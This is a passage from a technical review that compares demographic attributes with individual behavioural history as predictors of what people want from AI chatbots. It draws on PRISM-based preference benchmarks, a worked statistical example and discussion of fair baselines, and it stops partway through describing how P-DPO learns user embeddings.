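# Demographic attributes versus behavioural history as predictors of what people want from AI

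## Group traits, individual history and how predictions are scored

Personalisation means adapting a system's output to the person using it. A streaming service orders its catalogue differently for each subscriber, and a chatbot may answer one user in two lines and another in two pages. Designers can base this adaptation on facts that place the person in a social group, such as age, gender or country, or on a record of what that person has chosen, rated or said before. Researchers have studied which of the two predicts better for chatbots, opinion polls, ratings of offensive text, and film and shopping recommendations.

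*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes personalisation as a standard feature of AI services with hundreds of millions of users. Most of these services insert information about the user into the model's instructions. Survey organisations do something similar to simulate respondents. *Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026) reports that in 2026 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, gave a language model each panel member's demographic profile and earlier answers and had it complete new questionnaires as that person. A language model that stands in for one real person in this way is called a digital twin.

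### What counts as demographic and what counts as history

Demographic attributes are facts that place a person in a social group: age, gender, ethnicity, education, country, religion. Ideology means political party and where people place themselves politically, for instance on a left-right scale. Ideology is hard to classify. A party is a group, but people mostly join or favour one because of opinions they already hold, so a profile that includes party also includes a rough summary of many opinions.

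Studies differ in what they count as demographic. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared language models with 60 US "demographic groups", including Democrats, self-described conservatives and people over 65. *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions* (Hwang, Majumder and Tandon, 2023) used the same survey data but separated eight demographic attributes from ideology, although its illustration of two people with "shared demographics" lists both as political independents. The 14 demographic variables in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) include party, ideology and how often a person attends religious services, which is closer to a habit than to a group. When the task is to predict opinions on gun laws, demographics may look like a strong predictor if they include party and a weak one if they don't,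 even with the same data and model.

Behavioural history is a record of a person's earlier choices, ratings or conversations. Survey history is a person's earlier answers to survey questions, which are information about the individual but not observed behaviour. Stated preferences are what people say they want from an AI system, which can differ from what they choose.

People's stated preferences can differ from their choices. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people to choose which of two described emails they would rather have AI help them draft, collecting 750 choices in all. Participants then ranked the features that had driven their choices. They put urgency first, but it had no correlation with what they chose, while the effort of writing the email had a correlation of 0.597. Weighting the features by their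 stated importance predicted 57.7% of choices, compared with 58.9% for equal weights and 61.3% for weights inferred from the choices. The emails were hypothetical, and participants ranked effort only just behind urgency (average ranks of 2.18 and 2.06), so it would be too strong to conclude that people do not know what they want. But a study that counts stated preferences as behavioural history is testing a weaker predictor than a record of choices.

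Many studies also mix the categories. Peng and colleagues, for example, gave their digital twins full profiles containing answers to over 500 questions, including the 14 demographic variables. Comparing such a profile with demographics alone measures what individual answers add to group traits, but not how well those answers would predict on their own.

### Groups and their members

A difference between groups can mislead when it is used to predict something about a person, an error statisticians call the ecological fallacy. *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) is the classic demonstration, using 1930 US census data on people aged ten and over. About 10% of foreign-born residents were illiterate, against 3% of the native-born, so foreign birth and illiteracy had a small positive correlation across individuals (+0.118). But when Robinson correlated each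 state's percentage of foreign-born residents with its percentage of illiterate residents, the result was −0.526. Using the country's nine large census divisions instead of states, it was −0.619. Immigrants were illiterate more often than natives, but states with more immigrants tended to have lower illiteracy overall, so inferring the individual correlation from the state figures would give the wrong sign.

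Percentages for an area do not show how two traits combine in its residents. If 20% of a state's people are foreign-born and 4% are illiterate, anywhere from none to one in five of its immigrants could be illiterate. Even when correlations across areas and across individuals have the same sign, they may differ in size. Robinson found that the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203 across individuals, 0.773 across states and 0.946 across divisions. The correlations were larger across areas because averaging removes most of the differences between residents.

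It is easier for an AI system to predict a group's average preference than one member's. Individual differences cancel out when a pollster estimates what share of women under 30 like short answers, but they matter when a chatbot is talking to one of those women. Kirk and colleagues had a language model play the part of each of their participants and rank four chatbots. Pooled over all participants, its rankings matched the human ones almost perfectly (correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 in two versions of the test). But it identified the individual participant's favourite only 32% and 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

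Demographic data can help a model reproduce differences between groups while barely improving its predictions for individuals. Wang and colleagues gave eleven language models eight earlier answers from each respondent in two US surveys, then added the respondent's 15-item demographic record. For the typical model, the record reduced the error of individual predictions by 3% in one survey and 1% in the other. In the first survey, the share of real differences between groups that the typical model reproduced rose from 22.6% to 41.8%.

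### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot must choose between a short and a long answer for users from two groups of equal size, A and B. Members of A prefer the short answer 60% of the time, and members of B prefer it 40% of the time. Overall, users prefer short answers half the time, so a system that has no information about the user is right 50% of the time, whichever it chooses. A system that uses group membership gives short answers to A and long ones to B, and is right 60% of the time.

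In this example, the group explains 4% of the variance in choices. If a short choice scores 1 and a long choice scores 0, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the average score. Here p is 0.5, so the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The group averages, 0.6 and 0.4, each differ from 0.5 by 0.1, so the variance between groups is 0.1² = 0.01, which is 4% of 0.25. The other 96% comes from differences between people who share the trait and from each person's own inconsistency. "Explains 4% of the variance" and "raises accuracy from 50% to 60%" describe the same fact here, though they sound like conflicting results.

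Figures of this size are realistic. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026), age, gender, education, income and left-right placement together predict answers to 42 European Social Survey items within countries with a median correlation of 0.21. That is about 4% of the variance, even with a measure of ideology included. The correlation is highest, at 0.47 (22% of the variance), for how people feel about their household income. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (2024) reports that personal background variables explain under 10% of the variance in many text-rating tasks.

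Suppose every person is one of two types. "Brief" types choose the short answer 80% of the time, and "detailed" types choose it 20% of the time. Two thirds of group A must be brief types for the group to average 60%, since 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.2 = 0.6. In group B, one third are brief types.

A system that sees one past choice and predicts that the person will repeat it is right 68% of the time. A brief type picks short twice with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and long twice with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which add up to 0.68, and the total is the same for detailed types. Adding the person's group does not change this figure, because the past choice outweighs the group in every combination. For example, membership of A makes the odds 2 to 1 that a person is a brief type, but a past long choice is four times as likely to come from a detailed type. Combining these gives odds of 2 to 1 that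 the person is a detailed type, so the system still predicts a long answer.

With two past choices, the chance that both match each other and the next one is 0.8³ + 0.2³ = 0.52. The two past choices differ in 32% of cases, and a system without group information must break these ties at random. Its accuracy is 0.52 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.68, no better than with one choice. Group information breaks the ties correctly 60% of the time, which raises accuracy to 0.52 + 0.32 × 0.6 = 0.712. With three past choices, ties are impossible. The majority matches the person's true type with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896, and accuracy is 0.896 × 0.8 + 0.104 × 0.2, or about 74%. Accuracy cannot exceed 80% however long the record is, because people depart from their own type one time in five.

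| What the system knows about the person | Accuracy without the group | Accuracy with the group |
|---|---|---|
| No past choices | 50% | 60% |
| One past choice | 68% | 68% |
| Two past choices | 68% | 71.2% |
| Three past choices | 73.8% | 73.8% |
| The person's type | 80% | 80% |

The result depends heavily on there being two types. Suppose the group figures stayed at 60% and 40%, but all members of a group were alike, each choosing short with the group's probability. A past choice would then only indicate the person's likely group, and predicting from it would succeed 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, compared with 60% when predicting from the group itself. If each person instead always chose the same way, one past choice would predict the next 100% of the time. Group percentages alone cannot distinguish these cases because, as Robinson pointed out, totals do not determine the figures that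 make them up. The gap between the groups matters as well. Had the group figures been 75% and 25%, predictions from the group alone would have been right 75% of the time, more often than predictions from three past choices.

The example also assumes that tastes are stable and that past choices concern the same kind of decision as the next one. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, describe a user who usually likes detailed explanations but today asks for a short one. They fitted a statistical model of taste to about 128,000 votes from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous chatbot answers, and found that users differ in how much they like length and tables. They then estimated how often a system that picks among ten chatbots' answers would beat the single best chatbot. The estimate was 54% if the system used only the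 request, 55% if it used only the user's tastes, and 65% if it used both. Learning tastes from 40 simulated choices achieved 58% of the improvement over using the request alone that full knowledge of those tastes would bring. These figures come from a fitted model, not a live trial, but they support the idea that people have lasting tastes in answer style, and they show how much the value of knowing those tastes depends on also using the request.

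### What a fair comparison needs

An accuracy figure means little unless it is compared with what a system could score without any information about the individual. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) predicted the answers of 1,052 Americans to a long-running social survey. Using demographics, their language model was right 60.4% of the time, well above the 35% for random guessing but only 1.1 percentage points above the 59.3% for always giving the sample's most common answer.

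When researchers train a model, the matching baseline is a pooled model, which is trained on everyone's preferences together and has no information about the individual user. Without this baseline, researchers can credit personalisation with gains that come from training on human preferences in general. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, people clearly preferred a personalised chatbot to an off-the-shelf one, but only slightly preferred it to a pooled one.

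The upper end of the scale is self-consistency, the rate at which a person's repeated judgements agree. When Park and colleagues repeated their survey after two weeks, participants matched their earlier answers 79.5% of the time. A language model given both interviews and survey answers reached 72.8% accuracy. That is about two thirds of the way from the 59.3% baseline to the 79.5% ceiling, while demographics get about a twentieth of the way. Some researchers instead divide accuracy by self-consistency and ignore the baseline. Demographics would then score 76% and the interviews and survey answers 92%. This makes demographics look like a decent predictor, even though they barely improve on the baseline.

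Self-consistency is a practical ceiling on prediction accuracy, not a strict limit. In the worked example, a person's two choices agree 68% of the time, but a system that knew the person's type would predict correctly 80% of the time, because comparing two noisy answers counts the noise twice. Self-consistency also depends on the time between the two answers. Kirk and colleagues compared participants' ratings with their rankings in the same sitting, and even then the favourite chatbot was the same in only 68.8% of cases.

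Both kinds of information should also be tested with the same prediction method. Park and colleagues further trained one openly available language model on other participants' answers, using either demographics or interviews and survey answers as input. The demographic version scored 62.2% and the other 75.2%, so the advantage of the richer data does not come from a better algorithm. A weak method can also hide useful information. In the European Social Survey analysis, ordinary regression on five background variables reached a median correlation of 0.21, while a language model's simulated answers averaged 0.027. Wang and colleagues ran a conventional statistical model alongside their language models for this reason, and for comparisons between groups it gained five to six times as much from the same demographic record. When a study finds that demographics did not help, the result may therefore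 reflect either a weak link between demographics and people's answers or the limits of the model used.

Extra inputs can improve a model's score by making it more flexible, even if they carry no information. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) controlled for this. They trained a model on toxicity ratings from 5,002 people, with a separate component for each rater, then added components for gender, age, education or sexual orientation. For comparison, they also shuffled raters among the groups at random. The model did no better with the real groups than with the random ones. For female raters, it scored 62.23 out of 100 without groups, 62.25 with real groups and 62.41 with shuffled ones.

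Orlikowski and colleagues also point out that earlier work on the same ratings started from group information and added individual data, whereas their study started from individual data and added group information. Each test measures what one source adds to the other, not that source's overall value. In the worked example, one past choice adds eight points to the 60% from group information, while group information adds nothing to the 68% from one past choice.

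How researchers divide their data determines which of these situations they test. Holding back some of a person's judgements tests prediction for known people, while holding back all of them tests prediction for new ones. A model can use what it has learned about a particular rater's quirks only in the first case. For raters outside the training data, *Beyond Demographics* (2025) reports negligible gains from rater identities, as expected, and, more surprisingly, from demographic attributes. The personalised chatbot in *PRISM-X* uses a generic user profile for anyone it has no data on. Designers of recommender systems call the lack of history for a new user a cold start. It corresponds to the top row of the table, the only row in which group traits had no other predictor to be compared with.

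### Accuracy and correlation

Accuracy measures how close each prediction is to the person's real answer, while correlation across people measures whether the predictions put people in the right order. Peng and colleagues give an example with two people of similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. A model given only demographics predicts 3 for both, so it is one point off each time. A model given full individual data predicts 3 and 5, which is no more accurate but correctly shows which person feels less in control.

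In real data, full profiles can improve correlation much more than accuracy. For one measure in the study, they raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. Across all outcomes, demographics and full profiles had almost equal accuracy, 0.746 and 0.748, but correlations of 0.145 and 0.197. The correlations show that the individual data helped somewhat, from a low base, which a reader would miss by looking only at accuracy. Accuracy matters more for a chatbot choosing the right length of answer, because its prediction needs to be close, while correlation matters more for a company deciding which customers to contact first, because it needs to rank them.

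Scores can also take a model's confidence into account. The Brier score does this by squaring the gap between the probability a model gave and what happened, and test loss is a similar measure. In the worked example, adding the group to one past choice leaves accuracy at 68% but makes the probabilities sharper. A member of A who chose a short answer before will do so again 73% of the time, while one who chose a long answer will repeat that choice only 60% of the time. The average Brier score falls from 0.218 to 0.213, a 2% improvement.

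Even "correlation" is ambiguous. Peng and colleagues compute it across people for each question, while other researchers compute it across questions for each person. The second version tends to be much higher because a model can score well by predicting the same answers for everybody, as long as those answers reflect which statements most people agree with and which they reject.

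## PRISM: predicting which chatbot reply a person will choose

To compare demographics with history as predictors of chatbot preferences, researchers need both, plus judgements of real replies, from the same people. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected such data from 1,500 people in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* and were, to their knowledge, the first to link detailed survey profiles to ratings of chatbot replies. They recruited English speakers born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. The sample includes census-matched groups from the UK and the US, but overall it leans towards White, Western and educated people.

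Participants first filled in a survey. Its demographic questions covered age, gender, education, employment, marital status, ethnicity, religion and country, but not ideology. Participants also described their values in a few sentences, wrote instructions for an ideal AI system, and used sliders to rate how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and creativity. Almost everyone wanted factual, fluent and helpful replies (average ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100). They disagreed much more about whether an AI system should reflect their own values (average rating of 54, with a standard deviation of 26). These stated preferences correlated only weakly with the reasons people later gave for choosing a reply.

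In the second stage, the researchers asked each participant to have six live conversations: two about anything, two about something that mattered to them, and two about something controversial in their community or country. Up to four of 21 language models replied to the opening message. The participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that the participant couldn't see. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, offering two alternative replies at each turn. This produced 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated replies.

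The researchers told the models to keep replies to 50 words or fewer, so that length would not sway the ratings. PRISM therefore provides little evidence on whether people prefer long or short answers, one of the lasting differences in taste that Fradkin and colleagues found among Arena users.

### Group differences in topics and models

Kirk and colleagues sorted the opening messages into 22 topics. For each topic, they used a regression to estimate how the chance of raising it varied with gender, age, birth region, ethnicity and religion, after allowing for the type of conversation. Of the 638 demographic coefficients, 73 (11.4%) were significant at the 99% level, compared with about six expected by chance. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did. People over 55 asked about elections and travel more than people under 25 did, and participants from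 the US asked about abortion more than those from almost every other region.

Even so, the regressions explained only 3% of the variance on average, ranging from 0.8% for questions about AI to 11% for managing relationships. These figures include the strong effect of conversation type, so demographics alone explain less.

A large difference between groups can still predict little about what people discuss. Gender and LGBTQ+ issues make up about 20% of the messages from non-binary participants, compared with 3.6% of all messages. But about four in five messages from non-binary participants are about something else, and they wrote only 14 of the 286 messages on the topic, while women wrote 168.

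Some of the attributes are also hard to separate. Participants from the Middle East were much more likely to discuss the Israel–Palestine conflict, but 94% of them came from Israel and 57% were Jewish, so the effect could be due to nationality, religion or ethnicity.

The researchers ranked the models using pairwise comparisons. They imagined a person who repeatedly compares their current model with a randomly chosen challenger and switches with a probability equal to the challenger's win rate. A model ranks higher the more time this person spends with it. Relative to the overall ranking, Google's palm-2 fell four places among US participants, llama-7b fell seven places in Asia, and mistral-7b rose seven places in Africa.

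These shifts in rank are hard to interpret as effect sizes because two models with nearly equal scores can easily swap places. In random samples of 100 people, the top ten models became hard to tell apart. The ranking also changed with the subject of the conversation. Zephyr-7b did well on controversial topics and poorly in unguided chats, and claude-2 did the reverse.

Preferences also varied widely within a single country. In the US sample, the most popular model was chosen only 45% of the time when it appeared with three randomly selected others, compared with 25% by chance. Group membership did affect who benefited when one group chose a model for everybody. Models chosen by men tended to suit other people less well than models chosen by a representative sample, and models chosen by White participants left non-White participants worse off.

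Across 40 cases in which several people happened to rate exactly the same reply to the same message, the highest and lowest scores differed by 35.4 points on average. Three people who received the same answer to "Hello" gave it 24, 100 and 1. When one person unknowingly rated two identical replies, the scores differed by only 5.8 points on average. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because the identical replies usually appeared side by side and some people give higher scores in general. Many of the shared messages were also just greetings. Still, the comparison suggests that careless use of the slider doesn't explain most of the disagreement.

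### Two later studies of group preferences

*Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed PRISM to look for demographic differences in what people like about replies, using software that scores text for qualities such as reasoning, compassion and toxicity. People under 45 gave lower ratings than older people to toxic replies and to replies that told personal stories. But compassion, respect and shared interests appealed about equally to people of different genders, ages and ethnicities. Well-reasoned, nuanced replies did best overall.

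Some of the clearer differences in that study were linked to stated preferences and behaviour rather than demographics. People who said they wanted AI to reflect their values gave less credit for reasoning and more for curiosity, and people who wrote toxic messages rated toxic replies higher. The demographic categories were also coarse: under or over 45, male or not, White or not. Kyrychenko and colleagues estimated average differences between these groups and did not test whether those differences could predict an individual's choice.

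Wang, Cercas Curry and Plaza-del-Arco (2025), in *Your Mileage May Vary*, studied replies to personal and moral dilemmas. They report that preferences among these replies differ significantly between demographic groups. They also identify features of wording, such as tentative phrasing, that predict how groups differ, rather than which reply an individual will choose.

### From ratings to a prediction test

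*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) introduced PersonalRewardBench, a test in which a system is given a user's message and two replies and must predict which reply that particular user preferred. Random guessing is right half the time. The test uses data from PRISM and Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), but only the PRISM data includes demographic profiles, so only that part can compare demographics with history.

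Because PRISM contains ratings rather than paired choices, the researchers paired up the replies that a person had rated at the same turn. Four replies give six pairs. They dropped pairs with less than a 10% difference in rating, then applied three filters:

| Filter | PRISM pairs left | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only people with at least five pairs | 52,580 | 1,294 |
| Remove messages and replies that leave little room for personal taste | 26,663 | 734 |
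| Remove pairs on which five language models agree | 16,705 | 720 |

For the second filter, a language model judged whether reasonable people might disagree about which reply was better. Its judgements matched the researchers' labels 83% of the time. For the third, five language models predicted which reply the user had preferred. When all five predictions matched, the researchers discarded the pair, reasoning that the choice was either obvious or a mistake by the user.

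The third filter has a large effect on the scores because it removes the pairs that are easy for language models. A language model with no information about the user will therefore score close to 50%, even if it would do better on ordinary conversations. The filter is also an indirect way to find pairs that people disagree about, since disagreement among five language models does not mean that people would disagree.

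Ryan and colleagues set aside half of the people for testing, which gave 378 test users from PRISM. They sorted each person's conversations by time, used the first 70% as history and predicted choices in the last 30%, so no system could learn about a person from later conversations.

They tested two kinds of system. The first is a language model acting as a judge, which is given the two replies and any information about the user and predicts which reply the user would prefer. The second is a reward model, which is trained on many human choices to score each reply. In the usual version, the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if A scores one point higher, it is 73%.

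A pooled reward model gives a reply the same score whoever the user is, so if two people prefer different replies from the same pair, it will be wrong about one of them. A personalised reward model can give the same reply a different score for each user.

### How SynthesizeMe uses past choices

SynthesizeMe turns a person's past choices into a prompt for a language model. This is difficult because most people have made few choices, and a choice doesn't show why the person made it. Someone who prefers one of two replies about abortion may agree with its position or just like its tone.

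SynthesizeMe first shows a language model some of the person's past pairs of replies, without saying which reply the person chose. The model suggests what the person might care about and guesses which reply they chose. SynthesizeMe discards the explanations that led to wrong guesses. It repeats this ten times with different random subsets of the pairs and keeps the set of explanations that best helps the model predict other past choices held back for checking.

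The language model then uses these explanations to write a persona, a short description of the person and their preferences. Finally, SynthesizeMe repeats the guessing procedure with the persona in the prompt to select the past choices that work best as examples. The finished prompt contains the persona and these examples.

Each explanation needs to be checked against other choices because a correct guess does not prove it right. With two replies to choose from, even a bad explanation leads to the correct reply about half the time. If only a handful of choices are held back for the check, some bad explanations will pass it too.

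Ryan and colleagues tested whether the personas describe real individuals by comparing them with what PRISM participants had said they wanted from AI. Another language model judged whether each persona and statement matched. Personas written by a 70-billion-parameter model matched the right person's statement 56.1% of the time and a random other person's about 46% to 47% of the time. The personas contain some individual information, but much of their content would fit almost anybody.

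### Results on PersonalRewardBench

The researchers ran the test with three sizes of Llama, Meta's family of openly available models. The table gives the percentage of PRISM choices each system predicted correctly. "Improved instructions" means the smaller models wrote personas using instructions the researchers had refined with the 70B model.

| Information or method | 3B | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
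| **Language model as judge** | | | |
| No user information | 51.65 | 52.80 | 54.35 |
| Demographics | 54.95 | 54.06 | 53.89 |
| Notes from earlier conversations | 50.86 | 54.17 | 54.20 |
| Past choices as examples | 51.70 | 54.93 | 57.76 |
| Persona | 51.12 | 53.66 | 53.84 |
| Persona and examples | 51.52 | 53.30 | 56.99 |
| Persona, improved instructions | 52.21 | 54.95 | – |
| Persona and examples, improved instructions | 52.09 | 55.24 | – |
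| **Reward model** | | | |
| Pooled, no user information | 61.66 | 64.29 | 63.50 |
| Pooled, with persona added | 61.53 | 63.11 | 64.03 |

The 95% confidence intervals are about ±1.25 points for the judges and ±1.7 points for the reward models. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because several pairs often come from one person's ratings of the same four replies.

Ryan and colleagues conclude that interactions are more useful than demographics. The best support comes from the 70B judge, which scored 57.76% with past choices as examples and 53.89% with demographics. Using demographics was no better than using no user information.

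However, the advantage of history came from showing the model the person's actual choices. With the same 70B model, a persona without examples scored 53.84% and notes from earlier conversations scored 54.20%. Both were drawn from the person's history, but neither was clearly better than demographics.

Whether history predicts better than demographics also depends on the model. With the 8B judge, the best history prompt beat the demographic prompt by only 1.2 points, within the margin of error. With the 3B judge, the demographic prompt scored 54.95%, while no history prompt exceeded 52.21%. A small model may be able to use a short list of traits but not a long prompt of past conversations. The wording could also matter. The researchers took the demographic prompt from an earlier study, so it differs from the no-information prompt in more than the added traits.

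A history prompt did help a wider range of models. SynthesizeMe raised accuracy on PRISM for all seven models tested from the Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, by 0.5 to 2.8 points. The researchers did not report results for demographic prompts with these models.

The paper also argues for history by comparing the demographic prompts with three existing personalised reward models that use past choices, but this argument is weaker. One of them, Variational Preference Learning, compresses a person's choices into a set of numbers and uses these to adjust its scores. With the 8B model it reached 58.23%, compared with 54.06% for the demographic prompt. But unlike the judge, it had also trained on the choices of other PRISM users. The 4.17-point difference therefore combines the effects of the information and the training. A fair comparison would have needed a similar reward model trained on demographics.

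The 70B pooled model scored 63.50%, 5.7 points above the best history prompt, which shows how much training can contribute. General preferences were more useful here than either source of personal information. Adding a persona changed the pooled model's accuracy by −1.2 to +0.5 points, too little to distinguish from zero. This fits the results of *PRISM-X*, the follow-up with returning participants, where personalisation had a small advantage over a pooled model.

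Ryan and colleagues trained the pooled model on the unfiltered data, including test users' earlier choices, while the personalised reward models were trained on the smaller filtered set. The pooled model's lead over those models may partly reflect its larger training set.

### Later tests with PRISM data

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *P-GenRM*, compare demographics and history more cleanly, using the same benchmark and changing the information given to the same language model. Without user information, the 8B judge was right 52.58% of the time and the 70B judge 54.09%. Demographics raised this to 52.96% and 54.21%, gains of at most 0.4 points. Past choices raised it to 56.24% and 57.11%, gains of 3.7 and 3.0 points. This supports Ryan and colleagues' conclusion about prompts and extends it to the 8B size, where their own evidence was weak. It does not explain the result for the 3B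 model, which Zhang and colleagues did not test.

They also compared several kinds of personal information using o3, a stronger model from OpenAI, on a 15% sample of PRISM:

| Information given to o3 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 62.42% |
| The person's description of their values | 63.22% |
| Demographics | 63.34% |
| The person's ratings of what matters in a reply | 63.63% |
| Persona inferred from history | 64.02% |
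| The person's instructions for an ideal AI system | 64.24% |
| Persona, instructions and ratings together | 66.17% |

History again beat demographics, but only by 0.7 points, and people's own written instructions did slightly better than history. The table gives no margins of error, so the order of the middle rows may not mean much. The results still suggest that the comparison should include stated preferences, which helped o3 about as much as a persona based on actual choices, even though they correlated weakly with people's later reasons for choosing replies.

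P-GenRM is a reward model that reads a user's past choices, writes a persona and scoring criteria for the current conversation, and then scores the replies. It predicted 65.32% of PRISM choices at the 8B size and 66.21% at 70B, compared with 63.27% and 63.44% for a pooled model. This is better evidence than SynthesizeMe offers that personal history can improve on general preferences. But P-GenRM also differs from the pooled model in its training and in reasoning before it gives a score. The paper tests the system without some stages of training but not without the user's history, so the improvement of two to three points cannot all be credited to history.

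The researchers then had the 8B model score each pair several times and averaged the results. Some of these runs used the preferences of other users with similar tastes. With 16 runs based on the user's own history and eight based on similar users, accuracy rose to 68.06%. Although the similar users were matched by their choices rather than by demographics, the eight runs based on them reached only 57.65% on their own, well below the 65.32% from a single run based on the user's own history.

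Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *EpiPersona* how much the pooled model's performance depends on its training data. They used the same split of users, but their pooled model scored only 56.58% at 3B and 57.11% at 8B, around five and seven points below Ryan and colleagues' versions, most likely because it was trained only on the filtered data. In this more equal comparison, their history-based reward model did better than the pooled one, scoring 60.23% at 3B and 58.54% at 8B. A company with millions of ratings may gain less from personal history than these figures suggest, because its pooled model will already be strong.

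Their results also show that past choices do not always help as examples. A 70B judge scored 55.90% without user information and between 55.81% and 56.42% when it saw one, three or five similar past choices. In the study by Ryan and colleagues, examples improved a 70B judge by 3.4 points. Their method, SynthesizeMe, tries several sets of examples and keeps the one that best predicts held-back choices, while the method in this test only retrieves similar past conversations.

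The current conversation matters too. Zhang and colleagues separated choices by how closely the conversation resembled the person's earlier ones. On the less similar conversations, accuracy fell by 14.4 and 17.8 percentage points for two methods that write a single fixed persona, and by 4.3 points for their own method, which adapts the persona to the conversation. *EXACT* (Yu, Xing and Xue, 2026) gives examples of people who want a structured answer to one question and flowing text for another. Its system looks up the most similar past message and reuses the preferences it inferred there.

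EXACT predicted about 66% of PRISM choices, compared with 55% to 59% for a language model that had the user's history in its prompt. These figures are less reliable than those from the benchmark. Each of the three test samples had ten people with about 20 pairs each, and only a fifth of those pairs, around 40 per sample, were used for testing. Yu and colleagues also split each person's pairs at random, so EXACT could have learned from other replies to the same message it was tested on. They did not test demographics as a predictor.

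None of these accuracy figures comes from a reward model trained with demographic attributes as an input. The evidence against demographics on PersonalRewardBench comes entirely from tests that put them in prompts, which can be a weak way to use them, as the European Social Survey analysis showed. A separate reanalysis of PRISM measures how much information each kind of description gives a model about a person's choices.

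### Predicting what people type

In *Personalized Autocompletion of Interactions with LLM-based Chatbots*, Goren, Kalinsky and colleagues found demographics more useful, though for a different task. They tested systems that suggest how to finish the message a user is typing, and measured the share of characters the user would not have to type. Their PRISM data covered 246 people.

With no personal information, Mistral 7B saved 26.48% of characters when it could show one suggestion. A short introduction to the user raised this to 29.06%, and all of the user's earlier messages raised it to 30.51%. The figure was 26.76% with one earlier message, 28.25% with three and 29.78% with five. The introduction helped more than three messages but less than five, which makes it useful for new users with little history.

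The introduction combined demographic facts, such as age, country, education and number of children, with statements about what the person valued. The study cannot show how much of the gain came from each.

Combining the introduction with all earlier messages gave 30.43%, no better than the messages alone. When the system could show five suggestions, the combination saved 45.22% of characters, slightly more than the messages alone (44.10%) or the introduction alone (41.40%). A second model, Phi-3.5-mini, also did slightly better with both sources than with either one.

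Goren and colleagues then used the same personal features to choose among suggestions the system had already written. Savings fell from 26.96% to 24.43%, even though a much stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, made the choices. The researchers suspect that the features contain too little information about how a person writes. Choosing among suggestions is closer to the PersonalRewardBench task than writing them is, and demographics were also of little help to the larger models on that benchmark.

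The design of PRISM probably makes history look less useful than it would be in everyday chatbot use. Participants had only about six conversations each, and the researchers encouraged them to vary the subject. Goren and colleagues ran the same autocompletion test on WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, where one earlier message raised Mistral's savings from 26.75% to 33.93% and ten raised them to 37.83%. Ryan and colleagues found a similar contrast when predicting choices. On Chatbot Arena, accuracy rose by about 0.8 points with each additional past choice. Accuracy did not improve as steadily on PRISM, probably because many of the past choices came from the same few conversations.

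## PRISM-X: testing personalised chatbots on the people they were built for

A system that can identify which old reply a person preferred may still be unable to write new replies that the person likes. To test this, Kirk and colleagues went back to the PRISM participants in September 2025, about 22 months after the original study, and 530 people from 52 countries returned to chat with models that used their earlier data.

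The share of participants who used language models daily rose from 5.3% in 2023 to 32.3% in 2025. Participants' stated preferences changed less. When they saw the instructions they had written for an ideal AI system in 2023, 92% agreed that these still represented their preferences, although nearly half made some edits.

### Four chatbots, compared blind

Each participant talked to four models:

- **Generic:** Llama 3.1 8B as Meta released it, with no information about the user.
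- **Pooled:** the same model after further training (fine-tuning) on all PRISM participants' choices together.
- **Individual:** the same model after fine-tuning on the same choices, with a user embedding, a set of numbers learned from each person's own choices.
- **Prompted:** a Llama model without this fine-tuning, but with a description of the user in its instructions.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions of the prompted model. The model had either 8 or 70 billion parameters, and its instructions contained the person's demographic attributes, either alone or with a longer written summary.

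Participants completed four rounds. Three used the same kinds of conversation as the original study, and the fourth was about emotional wellbeing. In each round, the participant wrote one message, saw four anonymous replies in random positions and picked a favourite. They then chatted with all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them and rated each conversation from 0 to 100.

### How the model learns a user embedding

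The pooled model used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way of training a language model on people's choices between replies. The individual model used P-DPO, which Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) developed from DPO in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*.

DPO scores a reply by how much more likely the language model has become to write it since training began, so it does not need a separate reward model. The score is β × ln(new probability ÷ original probability), where β is a constant (0.5 in PRISM-X). Suppose training has made the reply a person chose four times as likely and the reply they rejected half as likely. The scores are 0.5 × ln 4 = 0.69 and 0.5 × ln 0.5 = −0.35. Putting the difference of 1.04 into the reward-model formula from the previous section gives a 74% chance that the person prefers the first reply. Training adjusts the model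 to raise this probability across all the recorded choices.

P-DPO adds a personal component in four steps:

1. A language model converts each word or part of a word into a list of numbers before processing it. P-DPO places ten extra lists in front of the user's message, like ten invented words that only the model can interpret. These lists are the user embedding.
2. Learning ten separate lists for every person would take more data than most people provide. P-DPO therefore learns a small set of shared components, ten in PRISM-X, and gives each person ten weights that determine how to mix them.
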